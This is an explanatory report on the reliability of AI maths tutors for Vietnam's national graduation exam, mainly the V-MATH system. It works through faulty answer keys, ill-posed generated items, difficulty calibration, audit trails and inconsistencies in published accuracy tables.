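# Reliability and audit trails in AI tutors for national school exams

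## What an AI exam tutor does and why its errors matter

An AI exam tutor is a program that helps students prepare for a school exam. It writes practice questions, solves and explains them, marks the student's answers and advises what to study next. It runs on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and produces answers by predicting what comes next. An LLM can produce a new question with a full solution in seconds, which makes practice material cheap and almost unlimited, but also means the student may be the first person to see a mistake.

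One such system, V-MATH, prepares students for the mathematics paper of Vietnam's national high school graduation exam. In *V-MATH*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) published the system's design with sample questions, solutions and test scores, so outsiders can check much of its work.

### The exam

An exam is high-stakes when its result decides something the student cannot easily change later. Vietnam's graduation exam has two main purposes under the Ministry of Education and Training's regulation, as amended in 2026: its results count towards graduation, and universities use them to select students. Mathematics is compulsory, and 1,204,180 candidates registered for the mathematics paper in June 2026, according to Việt Nam News' *Record 1.22 million sit nation's 2026 graduation exams* (2026).

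The effect of a single mark differs between the two uses. Lao Động's *Candidates taking the graduation exam with 15 points or higher are eligible* (2026) gives the official graduation formula, which averages a student's exam marks with their school marks. With four exam subjects, losing half a mark in mathematics lowers the graduation score by about 0.06 on a ten-point scale, which will rarely matter.

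University entry offers less protection against a low exam score. Sources disagree on how many students get in on exam scores. *High school graduation exam scores account for more than 50% in university* (Chân Phúc, 2026) puts the share for 2025 above half, while an official quoted in SGGP's *University admission plans for 2026 to be unveiled no later than October* (2025) gave 39.1 percent, behind school transcripts at 42.4 percent. By either figure, the exam is one of the main routes. Universities and colleges filled only about 90 percent of their places in 2025, so students are presumably competing for particular courses. From 2026, scholarships in basic sciences and key engineering fields also depend on exam results in mathematics and four other subjects (SGGP, *More than 1.2 million students take high school graduation examination*, 2026).

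An AI exam tutor's errors can harm students indirectly, even though it has no part in marking the real paper. A student might learn a faulty method, or spend the last weeks before the exam on a topic they were never weak in.

The paper lasts 90 minutes and has 22 questions in three sections. The marks below come from *Cấu trúc định dạng đề thi kỳ thi tốt nghiệp trung học*, a copy of the ministry's 2024 exam structure on the legal database Thư Viện Pháp Luật.

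| Section | Questions | What the student does | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 12 | Chooses one of four options | 0.25 each, 3 in all |
| II | 4, each with four statements | Judges every statement true or false | Up to 1 each, 4 in all |
| III | 6 | Enters a short answer | 0.5 each, 3 in all |

In Section II, one correct judgement out of four earns 0.1 points, two earn 0.25, three earn 0.5, and only all four earn the full mark. A student who misjudges one statement therefore loses as much as by getting two multiple-choice questions wrong. If a tutor explains three statements correctly and the fourth wrongly, a student who repeats its answers would earn only half the mark.

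In *Vài suy nghĩ về ma trận và cấu trúc của đề thi*, a guide for teachers, the Hanoi mathematics professor Cung explains that the ministry's draft answer sheet has only four boxes for a short answer, including any minus sign and decimal comma. Each question needs exactly one answer that fits in the boxes, and often an instruction on rounding. If a necessary rounding instruction is missing, a student can do all the mathematics correctly and still not know what to enter.

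Exam writers choose a paper's content using a specification matrix, which is the exam authority's table of topics, question formats and difficulty levels. V-MATH's version has three levels: recognition (recalling a definition or basic property), comprehension (interpreting or transforming the information given) and application (working through several steps in an unfamiliar setting). Cung proposes example matrices, which are not the ministry's own. In one, Section I has six questions on algebra and calculus, four on geometry, and two on statistics and probability. The mix of difficulty levels depends on the exam's purpose. Cung would give recognition 40 percent of a paper that is mainly for graduation, but 30 percent if the larger universities will use it to select students, with the other 10 percent going to application. A practice paper with the wrong mix of topics or levels can therefore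 prepare students for the wrong exam even if all its mathematics is correct.

### One question and its record

Exam designers call a single question an item. In one of V-MATH's sample items, for Section III, the student has to find the area of a playground inside a rectangular community area of 60 by 80 metres. Flower beds with parabolic edges take up the rest of the rectangle, each reaching 20 metres in from the middle of a side.

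The worked solution, meaning the step-by-step derivation that the student sees, models the edge of a bed as the curve $y = 20 - x^2/45$, with $x$ running from −30 to 30. The area under that curve is 800 square metres. Two beds take up 1,600 of the rectangle's 4,800 square metres, leaving 3,200 for the playground. The item's answer key, which is the answer that the system stores as correct and marks against, is therefore 3200. V-MATH keeps the key and solution in one record with the item's curriculum topic, difficulty level and a list of what to revise.

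Even this published example contains a mistake. The solution printed in the paper's appendix ends with an instruction to choose option B, but the item has no options. The area is correct, so the mistake causes only some confusion.

For questions from past papers, a developer can compare the system's answer key with the official one. Questions the tutor writes itself have no official key, so the accuracy of their answers depends on the system that produced them. The tutor also cannot draw on the coming exam, because the ministry treats papers and keys as state secrets until their release, as SGGP notes.

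### How V-MATH divides the work

V-MATH runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, but its designers built it so that the model can be replaced. It divides its work among four agents, each a language model with its own instructions and task.

- The **planner** receives a request from a student or teacher and splits it into smaller jobs.
- The **question generator** reads the specification matrix and past papers and writes new items, with answers and solutions.
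- The **solver** works through whole papers or single questions, including scans and screenshots, and adds alternative methods and common pitfalls.
- The **study adviser** takes a student's practice results, links the mistakes to skills and proposes exercises.

They share a memory. Its main part holds the matrix, each student's history, and a bank of past questions with solutions. Two text logs record the planner's jobs and the agents' use of tools. Another store, the case memory, records past situations, what the system did in each, how well it turned out, and what situation followed. When a similar situation comes up, the system retrieves old cases and adapts them.

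When a student who keeps losing marks on areas under curves asks for practice, the planner looks up the student's history and passes the job to the generator. The generator produces an item, such as the playground question, and the solver supplies the explanation. The student enters an answer, and the system compares it with the key. The adviser receives the score, the time stamps and the details of any wrong answers, and picks the next exercises. The system then saves the episode in the case memory.

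Suppose the system counts one flower bed where there are two. The answer key becomes 4,800 minus 800, or 4000. That number looks plausible and fits the four boxes, and every other step of the solution is sound. A student who correctly enters 3200 is marked wrong, which is a false rejection. A classmate who also overlooked the second bed enters 4000 and is marked right, which is a false acceptance.

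The marking error also affects what each student practises next. The adviser relies on the results, which wrongly show that the student cannot find areas by integration, so it sets more exercises on a skill the student already has. The classmate, who does need help, gets none.

The case memory can then spread the error to other students. V-MATH rates its past advice partly by whether scores improved. If a student learns the faulty method and later items contain the same fault, the student's scores will rise and V-MATH will store the episode as a success. It may then draw on that episode when it advises the next student with a similar profile.

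Nguyen and colleagues report no incident of this kind, but the design makes one possible because the mark, the study plan and the stored case all depend on one key. An independent check on the key would guard against this. The solver does not provide one. Its designers describe its answers as verified, but in their method the system revisits and refines its own earlier steps. The generator and solver also run on the same underlying model, so a misreading in one may well recur in the other.

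Errors can also enter before the solver starts, when a separate tool converts a scan or screenshot into typeset text. If that tool drops a minus sign, the student receives a correct solution to a different question.

### Older tutoring software

Computer tutors are much older than language models. Chudziak and Kostka (2025), in *AI-Powered Math Tutoring*, name AutoTutor and ASSISTments as early examples. AutoTutor, from the late 1990s, held typed conversations with students, using questions, expected answers and hints that its designers had scripted. In ASSISTments, a homework platform, teachers and researchers write the problems, answers and hints. Both programs decide what to show and when, but people wrote the material and could check it before any student saw it.

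Human authors also make mistakes in answer keys. When a question in a fixed bank is faulty, every student who reaches it sees the same fault, so complaints gather around that question and one correction fixes it for everyone. An AI exam tutor, by contrast, may write a question for a single student. If that student does not notice the fault, possibly nobody will, and if the student does notice, the teacher may have no copy of the question to check.

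Systems like V-MATH exist because teachers have little time to write new material, and students can end up memorising answers to a fixed bank's limited stock of questions. The alternative to a generated question is therefore often an old question or none, and seldom an equally fresh one that a teacher has checked.

### Other tutors of the same kind

V-MATH's division of labour is common. The platform that Chudziak and Kostka built in Warsaw has a tutoring agent, an exercise writer, a planner for exam revision and a memory of each student's misconceptions. It also has a conventional algebra program, which calculates by fixed rules instead of predicting text, but this helps only if the model has set the problem up correctly. Chudziak and Kostka compared models on a set of tutoring problems, with the algebra program available. The best solved 90 percent, so the model they chose from these to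 write exercises had failed on one problem in ten, though newer models are considerably stronger. The platform had also not yet been trialled with real students.

*GURUKUL AI* (Narang, Gosai and Singh, 2026) describes an open platform of the same name for Indian schools that does some of what an exam tutor does. The platform writes multiple-choice questions from textbook chapters, explains each option, and marks free-text answers with suggestions for improvement. It looks up passages in the national textbooks before responding, to keep its answers close to the syllabus. The developers have left out mathematics and physics for now because the model performs poorly at multi-step reasoning, and they plan to add personal study plans later.

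In a survey of 43 users, 86 percent agreed that Gurukul AI's answers matched the textbooks. This measures trust more than accuracy, since people who are still learning a subject have trouble spotting mistakes that are stated confidently. Narang and colleagues sensibly advise users to cross-check answers before relying on them, but this leaves the checking to the people who came to the tutor for help.

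### Reliability and the audit trail

Reliability here means that an AI exam tutor is right, is consistent, and stays right when the exam changes. In testing theory, reliability means that scores are consistent. Consistency is not enough for a tutor, because one that gave every student the answer 4000 would be perfectly consistent.

An AI exam tutor must get the answer key, the worked solution, the mark and the study advice right, and it can get one of these right while getting the others wrong. It must also be consistent, giving the same answer each time a question comes up and the same mark to two students who enter the same answer. Consistency is not guaranteed, because an LLM can respond differently to identical input.

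Change is the hardest of these to test in advance. Vietnam introduced the present format in 2025, including true/false questions with four statements, which Cung describes as new to many teachers. A high score on questions from 2019 to 2023 is weak evidence of how well a tutor handles them. Researchers call this problem distribution shift, meaning that the questions a system receives in use differ from those its developers built or tested it on. The ministry kept the format for 2026 but can revise the matrix again, and a developer who switches to a newer model changes the tutor even if the exam stays the same.

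No tutor will be right every time. V-MATH answered about 92 percent of the questions correctly in its authors' test on 50 exam sets. When a tutor is wrong, someone has to be able to find out what went wrong and who received the error. An audit log is the time-stamped record of what the system received, did and showed. An audit trail links these records so that someone else can reconstruct how an output arose and whom it reached. In the flower-bed example, a teacher with an audit trail could find the step that lost the second bed, list the students whom the system had marked against 4000, correct their marks and withdraw the advice that followed. Without the trail, the teacher could correct the answer key but wouldn't know which students to tell.

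V-MATH keeps two text logs that could form part of an audit trail, and Nguyen and colleagues call the system "auditable" in their introduction. But their conclusion lists transparent explanations and audit trails for high-stakes contexts as open challenges, along with reliability under distribution shift. The sample questions in the appendix support this caution. Every question is supposed to have a unique code, yet three different probability questions share the code 8_III_3, and three different geometry questions share 11_III_3. The codes identify a topic, a section and a difficulty level, so a teacher who received a complaint about "question 8_III_3" could not tell from the code which of the three the student had seen.

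## Writing practice questions

A generated item should pass through five steps before a student sees it. The system chooses a cell of the specification matrix, drafts an item to fit, solves the draft independently, checks its wording and difficulty, and releases or rejects it. V-MATH describes the first two steps but gives little detail on the rest. Four of its five authors also worked on *VeriMath* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a fuller pipeline for the same exam. VeriMath sends its drafts to teachers, and the paper shows failures as well as successes.

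### Choosing a cell and drafting the item

V-MATH's code 8_III_3 identifies one cell of the matrix: topic 8 (probability, judging from the samples), Section III and the third level, application. VeriMath's requests are narrower because each specifies a learning outcome from the Grade 12 curriculum, such as graph transformations, and a true/false item has a separate level for each of its four statements. A checker can compare the draft with these details, whereas almost any question about chance would satisfy a request for "probability".

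The model also needs examples of application-level short-answer questions from this exam. VeriMath retrieves past items of the same format and level from a bank of 4,555 teacher-labelled items and gives them to the model to show the expected style and depth. If the bank has too few suitable items, the system rejects the request.

Drafts can go beyond the syllabus at this step, because an LLM's training text covers far more than a school course. One VeriMath solution used a vector product to find the equation of a plane, and a reviewer said the way it was set out did not match the usual high-school treatment. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (An, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer case from a university data science course, in which a model wrote a question about a programming attribute that the lectures had never mentioned.

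Practice questions can also have the opposite fault of being too similar to each other. Two of the three V-MATH samples coded 8_III_3 are the same problem with different numbers. In one, someone moves a ball from a box of 6 red and 4 yellow balls into a box of 7 red and 3 yellow, then draws a red ball from the second box. The student must find the probability that the drawn ball is the one that was moved. The other sample uses marbles instead of balls. In both, the student takes the probability that the moved ball or marble was the colour drawn, and divides it by the sum of that probability and the number of that colour already in the second box. The answers are 0.6/7.6, or about 0.08, and 0.4/5.4, or about 0.07. Repeating a method is useful practice, but it gives little evidence of whether the student could solve a new problem.

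Automatic novelty scores tend to miss reused templates. V-MATH's score counts short runs of words that an item shares with past exams, so rewording alone lowers the score. VeriMath converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looks for the closest match in the question bank. Nguyen and colleagues warn that even this method may miss a reused template when only the numbers in the question have changed.

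### The two-factories item

The third sample with the code 8_III_3 concerns a company with two factories that make the same product. Factory I makes 60 percent of the output, and 4 percent of its products are defective. Factory II makes the other 40 percent, and 3 percent of its products are defective. A fair coin toss decides whether someone picks a product of factory I or a product "of both factories". Translated literally, the task is to find the probability of picking a defective product, given that it is a defective product of factory I, and to round it to two decimal places.

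The answer to that question is 1, since a defective product of factory I is certainly defective. The item was probably meant to ask something else: if the product turns out to be defective, how likely is it to have come from factory I? Taking "both factories" to mean their combined output, a defective product can turn up in three ways:

- the coin selects factory I and the product is defective: 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.020
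- the coin selects the combined output and the product is a defective one from factory I: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.012
- the coin selects the combined output and the product is a defective one from factory II: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.006

The total is 0.038, and factory I accounts for 0.032 of it, so the answer to the intended question is 0.032/0.038, or 0.84. Students could reasonably arrive at other answers too.

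| What the student takes the question to be | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Defective, given a defective product of factory I (as worded) | Certain | 1 |
| From factory I, given that it is defective (probably intended) | 0.032 / 0.038 | 0.84 |
| Defective and from factory I | 0.020 + 0.012 | 0.03 |
| Defective, given that it is from factory I | Factory I's own rate | 0.04 |

Even the intended question is ambiguous, because a student who takes "both factories" to mean an equal chance of either one will get an answer of 0.80.

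This is an ill-posed item, meaning one whose wording allows no answer, several answers or an unintended one. The V-MATH paper gives no answer key for it, so readers cannot tell which answer the system would accept. The rounding instruction suggests that the answer is not 1, and a student with plenty of exam practice would probably guess what was meant and enter 0.84. If 0.84 is the key, a student who takes the wording literally loses the mark.

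Nguyen and colleagues report three scores for V-MATH's generator: 96.7 percent compliance with the matrix, 7.8 percent overlap with past items, and an average teacher rating of 4.6 out of 5. The factory item could do well on compliance, which covers topics and difficulty levels, because it is recognisably a conditional probability question for Section III. It could also do well on overlap, which measures copying, because its garbled wording may make it look more original.

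The teachers rated clarity along with teaching value and appropriateness, so they could have caught the fault. But a high average doesn't rule out a bad item, since nine ratings of 5 and one of 1 also average 4.6. The paper does not report how many teachers took part or how many items they saw. It also does not report how often the generator's answer keys are right, which is what a student practising alone most needs to know.

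### Solving the draft independently

The best protection against a wrong answer key is to have something other than the generator solve the item without seeing the key. *ReverseMath* (2026) describes a way to do this. Its generator takes a solved problem, hides one of the numbers and asks for it, so the developers know the right answer in advance. A checking model then returns an answer, or reports that there is no unique answer or that the text reveals the hidden number. If it returns an answer, a conventional program compares this with the hidden number and accepts the item only if they match.

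Most new items have no built-in answer. *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis* (2026) derived its answer keys with three different models, checked that the models agreed, and validated the results by hand.

VeriMath's check is less independent because the same model writes and checks each question, under different instructions, and sees the answer key and solution when checking. A draft must pass the check three times in a row. If it fails, the model rewrites it based on the problems found, up to three times.

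One item's repair history shows what this can achieve. The first draft was a question about where a transformed cubic curve has a horizontal tangent, and its key, 1, was correct. A step meant to improve the draft then replaced it with a different question and a wrong key. After the checker rejected that, the model wrote a question about where the curve $h(x) = -x^3/16 + 1$ has a slope of −3, and gave the answer as 0.5. The checker rejected this too, since setting the slope, $-3x^2/16$, equal to −3 gives $x^2 = 16$, so both 4 and −4 are correct. The model changed the key to −4, but the checker rejected the item again because 4 was still possible. The last rewrite added the condition $x < 0$, and the item passed. The checker was right every time, but the faults it caught came from the pipeline's own rewriting.

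Multiple-choice items can also have two correct options. One VeriMath example, which the paper shows as the generator's output before any checks, asks for

$$\int_0^1 (2x+1)e^{x^2+x}\,dx.$$

The key is option A, $e^2 - 1$. Option D is $e^{x^2+x}$ with the limits 0 and 1 not yet substituted, so it also equals $e^2 - 1$.

Two teachers apparently missed a similar fault. The item about the plane offers $5x - 2y - 3z = 0$ as option A, the key, and $-5x + 2y + 3z = 0$ as option C. These equations describe the same plane, since multiplying one by −1 gives the other. Both teachers rated the item mathematically correct. They rejected it, but for poor clarity, and the paper lists its faults as a formatting error and a missing or incorrect solution step. An algebra program that compared each pair of options would have found both duplicates.

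An and colleagues give an example of a multiple-choice question with no correct option. It asks for part of a three-by-three table of numbers, but three of the four choices leave out a row, and the fourth has all three rows in reverse order. A checker that has to pick a letter will pick one anyway, so it should solve the question before it is given the options.

Having a checker solve the question a second time gives weaker protection against bad wording. Given the factory item, a capable model may guess the intended question, as the experienced student does, and answer 0.84. That would match the likely key, and the faulty sentence would go out to students. Making the checker write the question in symbols first would help, because "the probability of D, given D and I" is clearly 1, which doesn't match a key of 0.84.

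### Measuring difficulty

A sound item can still be at the wrong level. VeriMath's teachers define recognition as recall with at most one step of reasoning. In one item that passed review at this level, the student must find the integral of $f$ from 0 to 2, given $f'(x) = 3x^2 + 4e^x$ and $f(0) = 1$. The student has to integrate $f'$, use $f(0)$ to find the constant, and then integrate $f$. The reviewers still gave the item 4 out of 5 for level. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their levels are working labels that nobody has calibrated on students.

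Testing bodies calibrate difficulty with item response theory, which relates a student's chance of answering correctly to the student's ability and the properties of the item. Its two-parameter form is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the student's ability, usually on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The difficulty $b$ is the ability at which a student has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, as *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) explains. The discrimination $a$ measures how sharply the item separates stronger students from weaker ones.

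For an item of average difficulty ($b = 0$) with $a = 1.5$, a student one standard deviation above average has an 82 percent chance of answering correctly, and a student one standard deviation below has an 18 percent chance. If $a$ is 0.5, the chances are 62 and 38 percent, so a tutor learns much less about the student from a single answer. Multiple-choice items often need a third parameter for guessing, and items with part marks, like those in Section II, need an extended version of the formula.

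To estimate $a$ and $b$, a testing body gives the new item to a sample of students alongside other items and fits the curve to their answers. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) describes Brazil's ENEM, a national exam with millions of candidates a year, whose items are calibrated with this theory. The students' answers can also expose a faulty item. If the key to the factory item is 0.84 but the most careful students enter 1, strong students will do worse than expected and the estimate of $a$ will fall, perhaps below zero.

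Field testing is slow, so researchers have tried to predict difficulty from the text alone. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could sort 1,443 items from a college-admission reading and writing test into easy, medium and hard. The best model scored 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. All the models had trouble classifying hard items, and GPT-5.4, the newest GPT model in the study, tended to rate items as easier than they were. A more capable model may judge difficulty less accurately if it can answer nearly every item easily.

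Having a model play students of different abilities looks more promising. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), difficulty estimates from simulated students correlated at 0.75 to 0.82 with real results from the US national mathematics assessment. But the simulated students were poor at choosing the same wrong answers as real students, and question writers need to know those answers to write good multiple-choice options.

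Discrimination, or how well a question separates stronger students from weaker ones, is a separate problem from difficulty, because a hard question may be hard for everyone. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) reports that language models estimate discrimination badly.

Evidence from real school students is limited but fairly encouraging. In *EDUMATH* (2025), grade-school children did about as well on generated word problems as on human-written ones, and preferred the generated ones. This shows similar difficulty on short classroom problems, which are very different from a graduation exam.

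More detailed figures come from medical education. In *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, 159 medical students took a test that mixed AI-generated and human-written items. By a simpler index of discrimination, 56 percent of the AI-generated items fell below the acceptable threshold, against 26 percent of the human-written ones. Three AI items had negative values, meaning that weaker students did better on them than stronger ones. Human editing may not fix this. *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine* found that the two groups of items were similarly difficult, but the AI-assisted items discriminated less well. By contrast, *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* found no significant difference in discrimination, though the AI items were clearly easier.

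A tutor that writes a new item for every student cannot measure difficulty this way, because one answer is too little to fit a curve. The test-preparation platform Campus AI has this problem on a large scale. In *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale*, Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues (2026) counted 567,000 separate facts and skills that their company's system had generated for 13,000 students, and most of these facts and skills were practised by only one student each. To measure difficulty, a tutor has to give the same items to many students and accept some of the memorising that generated questions were supposed to prevent.

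### Releasing or rejecting the item

VeriMath gives the most relevant rejection rate for Vietnam's exam. Its automatic checks accepted 47 of 50 drafts from each of two small open models. Teachers then reviewed 83 drafts without knowing which model had written them, and rejected about 43 percent. They judged roughly 95 percent mathematically correct, but to pass, a draft also had to score at least 4 out of 5 for both level and clarity.

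The reviewers marked 32 faults. Fourteen were invalid problem statements, such as those with a missing condition or an impossible configuration, and only two were wrong answers. The fourteen seem inconsistent with the high marks for correctness, but two reviewers may have marked the same item, or some may have accepted the mathematics while objecting to the question. A tutor that checks only its answer keys would still miss much of what teachers reject. Larger models would presumably make fewer mathematical mistakes, but the study gives no reason to expect that their wording would suit the exam.

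An and colleagues found about two-thirds of their generated questions unsuitable. They typically generated at least 15 questions to get the five they needed, so the figure may partly reflect how many they needed. It also includes questions with milder faults, such as being trivial or having a correct option much longer than the others. Students averaged 89 percent on a quiz after a week of practice on the selected questions, compared with 73 percent after a week without. The two quizzes covered different material, so the practice may not account for the whole gain.

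Campus AI's results look better. A panel of models rejects about 36 percent of its exercises, and eight experienced high-school teachers rated 86.5 percent of a sample of the remaining exercises as good. They found that 2.2 percent were factually wrong and 3.6 percent had several valid answers, and they named difficulty as a weakness. Beauchesne and colleagues are describing their own company's product, which covers several subjects. Only 37 of the 446 exercises had more than one rater. Two teachers agreed that an exercise was good in 26 of those 37 cases, or 70 percent, so a stricter review would probably have passed fewer.

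Professionally written items are often rejected too. Maeda and Lu (2026), in *Automated item evaluation*, studied 52,759 items developed for state tests in American schools. The testing programme had permanently rejected 39 percent of the mathematics items, some before any student saw them and some after years of work. The reasons included content errors, extreme difficulty and poor discrimination, but also lost data. A high rejection rate is therefore not a serious fault in a question generator, provided the rejected items never reach students.

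Maeda and Lu trained a model to predict these rejections from an item's text. At a strict setting, it flagged 91 percent of the mathematics items that the programme had rejected, along with 44 percent of the acceptable ones. Of 1,000 similar drafts, about 377 would remain after screening, and about 35 of those would be bad, so the share of bad items would fall from 39 percent to 9 percent. Losing good drafts matters little when new ones are easy to generate. But the model's input did not include the answer keys or any diagrams, so it cannot replace the independent solution.

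These checks take too long for a live session. VeriMath needed more than two minutes per item on average with its faster model and nearly eight with its slower one. It makes more sense to build a question bank overnight, have teachers review it, and let the tutor choose from it during practice. A shared bank also lets the developer collect enough answers to measure each question's difficulty.

Some faults will still get through. In StudentBench, students disputed about 11 percent of the answers that one small model generated. Finding out which students saw a faulty item then depends on unique codes, which V-MATH's samples lack.

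## Solving exam questions and what accuracy figures show

An AI tutor solves an exam question by reading the page or image, converting it to text and formulas, working out an answer and checking it. The best current models rarely get school mathematics wrong, so reading, conversion and checking probably cause a growing share of a tutor's errors.

### From the page to the answer

A PDF records where each symbol sits on the page, but often not how the symbols make up a formula. *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026) tested three AI tools on the November 2026 mathematics paper of Korea's university entrance exam, the College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT). The formulas reached Claude Opus 5.5 as garbled text, and its output described converting the pages to images and reading those instead. Claude answered all 46 questions correctly. The free version of Perplexity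 could not recover a function graph from the PDF and left that question unanswered.

An unreadable diagram does more harm when the tutor answers anyway. One of V-MATH's sample questions asks for the horizontal asymptote of a curve, the level line the curve approaches far to the left and right. The text gives the curve only as $y = (ax+b)/(cx+d)$, so the student has to read the numbers off the graph. A solver that cannot read the graph can still rule out two of the four options, because they are vertical lines, and guess between $y = 1/2$ and $y = -1$. It will be right half the time, and the accuracy figure will count each correct guess as a solved question.

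In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025) measured how input format affects scores. They gave 24 models the November 2025 paper as typed text and, where a model could take them, as images. Models consistently scored higher with typed text, even though the text-only version left out the diagrams in eight of the 46 questions. To produce the text, six people copied out the questions and cropped the images, and a seventh reviewed the result.

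V-MATH relies on its conversion tool for this copying. Nguyen and colleagues list the handling of noisy scans and diagram-heavy problems among the things they still need to improve. Showing students the converted question next to the original would be a simple safeguard, since they can spot a missing minus sign without knowing how to solve the problem.

In mathematics, three-dimensional geometry stands out as a source of errors. V-MATH's remaining errors in Section III were mostly in coordinate geometry in space. Perplexity's only wrong answer on the CSAT paper was to a question about the area of a triangle inside a hexagonal prism.

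A solver can also get the geometry right but the final number wrong. One item generated by V-MATH describes the Moon's surface as a sphere, in coordinates where one unit stands for 2,000 km. The student has to place a relay station B on the surface so that it forms a right-angled isosceles triangle with two given points, then find its distance from a landing site C. The conditions put B at (2, 0, 0), and C is at (0, 2, 0), so the distance is $2\sqrt{2}$ units (about 2.83), or about 5,657 km. The correct answer is 5.66, because the item requires thousands of kilometres, rounded to the nearest hundredth. All three numbers fit the four boxes on the answer sheet, so the mistake can't be detected from the answer's length. Nguyen and colleagues report occasional rounding and formatting mistakes even in Section I, where V-MATH does best.

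### Scores on recent national exams

ZDNet Korea reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon both scored 450 out of 450 across all subjects of the November 2026 CSAT, without search or a calculator (이, 2026, *AI로 수능 풀었더니…GPT·제미나이 '만점', 한국 모델은*). Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 449.3. The best Korean model, LG's K-EXAONE 2.5, scored 414.7 overall but a full 100 in mathematics. The lowest score in the article was 352.8.

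Progress has been quick. In late 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *Korean AI Models Asked to Solve CSAT Math Problems* reported that most Korean models in a university test scored only in the 20s. That test used 50 hard questions, including 30 essay questions from entrance exams, so the two results are not directly comparable.

A university student ran the 450-point test unofficially. He entered the questions as text and attached only the figures as images, which removed most of the reading step. Jung uploaded PDFs, as a student might, and the free tools did noticeably worse.

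| Tool | Right | Wrong | No confirmed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (paid) | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Perplexity (free) | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT (free) | 32 | 2 | 12 |

The tools ran with different settings, so their results are not a fair ranking. Accuracy figures also depend on how the tester treats unanswered questions. ChatGPT's free version got 70 percent of all 46 questions right, but 94 percent of the 34 it answered. Leaving a question unanswered is much safer for a tutor than making a confident mistake, because the system can pass the question to a teacher.

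Full marks on one paper are also weaker evidence of reliability than they seem, because a model that gets 98 percent of such questions right has about a 39 percent chance of answering all 46 correctly. The CSAT does not test everything that Vietnam's exam does. Its short answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a perfect score is little evidence that a model would round the Moon answer correctly.

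In 2025, V-MATH answered 92.1 percent of questions correctly on 50 exam sets in Vietnam's current format, compared with 89.7 percent for OpenAI's o1-preview and 88.9 percent for GPT-4 Omni. V-MATH runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is newer than both of those models. The V-MATH paper does not report a score for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, so readers cannot tell how much V-MATH's four agents add. Pyeon and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored more than 97 out of 100 on a different exam, the November 2025 CSAT.

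### Single questions and whole papers

Item accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. Whole-paper accuracy is the share of exam papers answered without any errors, and it matters to a student who works through a full practice exam and trusts every solution. V-MATH reports 92.1 percent item accuracy and 64 percent whole-paper accuracy.

If errors on the 22 questions of a paper were independent, meaning that a mistake on one question made a mistake on another no more likely, the chance of a clean paper would be

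$$0.921^{22} \approx 0.16.$$

That would give about 8 error-free papers out of 50, but V-MATH reports 32. The same calculation for other accuracies shows how quickly small error rates add up.

| Item accuracy | Clean papers if errors are independent |
|---|---|
| 92.1% | 16% |
| 95% | 32% |
| 98% | 64% |
| 99% | 80% |
| 99.8% | 96% |

V-MATH's 64 percent is therefore what one would expect from a system that gets 98 percent of questions right.

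An item accuracy of 92.1 percent is compatible with 32 of the 50 papers having no mistakes if the mistakes cluster. The 50 papers contain 1,100 questions, so that accuracy leaves 87 mistakes, all of them in the other 18 papers, or nearly five per paper. A bad scan could cause this clustering by spoiling several questions at once, and some papers are harder than others.

Clustering is a less convincing explanation for the weaker models in the same table. Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, got 78.4 percent of questions right and reportedly solved 33 percent of the papers perfectly. If its errors were independent, it would solve about one paper in 200 perfectly. A model that misses more than one question in five is unlikely to answer a third of all papers without a mistake when every paper includes application-level questions. Perhaps the table uses "solved perfectly" loosely,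 or the two columns come from different tests.

V-MATH's lead over the other models is also smaller than it looks in percentages. Its six-point advantage over o1-preview on whole papers is a difference of three papers out of 50, which could easily be luck.

### Checking V-MATH's tables

The V-MATH paper reports two different accuracies for the same public set of 250 questions from the 2019 to 2023 exams. One table gives V-MATH 100 percent in every year. Another, which measures how much the system's memory helps, gives 88.1 percent without memory and 90.4 percent for the best version with it. An accuracy of 90.4 percent means 24 wrong answers out of 250. The conclusion repeats the 100 and 90.4 percent figures without explaining the difference. The lower figure may come from an earlier version of the system or from stricter marking, but the paper mentions neither.

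Even if the 100 percent figure is right, it may not measure mathematical ability. The questions had been public for years, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could have been trained on them. The paper also does not say whether V-MATH's own bank of past questions still contained them during the test. Pyeon and colleagues avoided the training problem by transcribing the CSAT exam and starting their tests within two hours of its release, using only models that were already available.

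The section scores do not match the overall score either. Nguyen and colleagues report 98.1 percent for Section I, 93.8 percent for Section II and 88.4 percent for Section III. Weighted by the 12, 4 and 6 questions in those sections, the scores average 94.7 percent, while the reported overall score is 92.1 percent.

A difference in counting could be the cause. The 93.8 percent may refer to single true/false statements, while the overall figure may count a Section II question only if all four statements are answered correctly. If the errors are independent, about 77 percent of those questions would count ($0.938^4$), and the overall average would be 91.7 percent, close to the reported figure. But the same rule gives o1-preview about 85 percent, compared with the reported 89.7, so no single way of counting seems to fit both.

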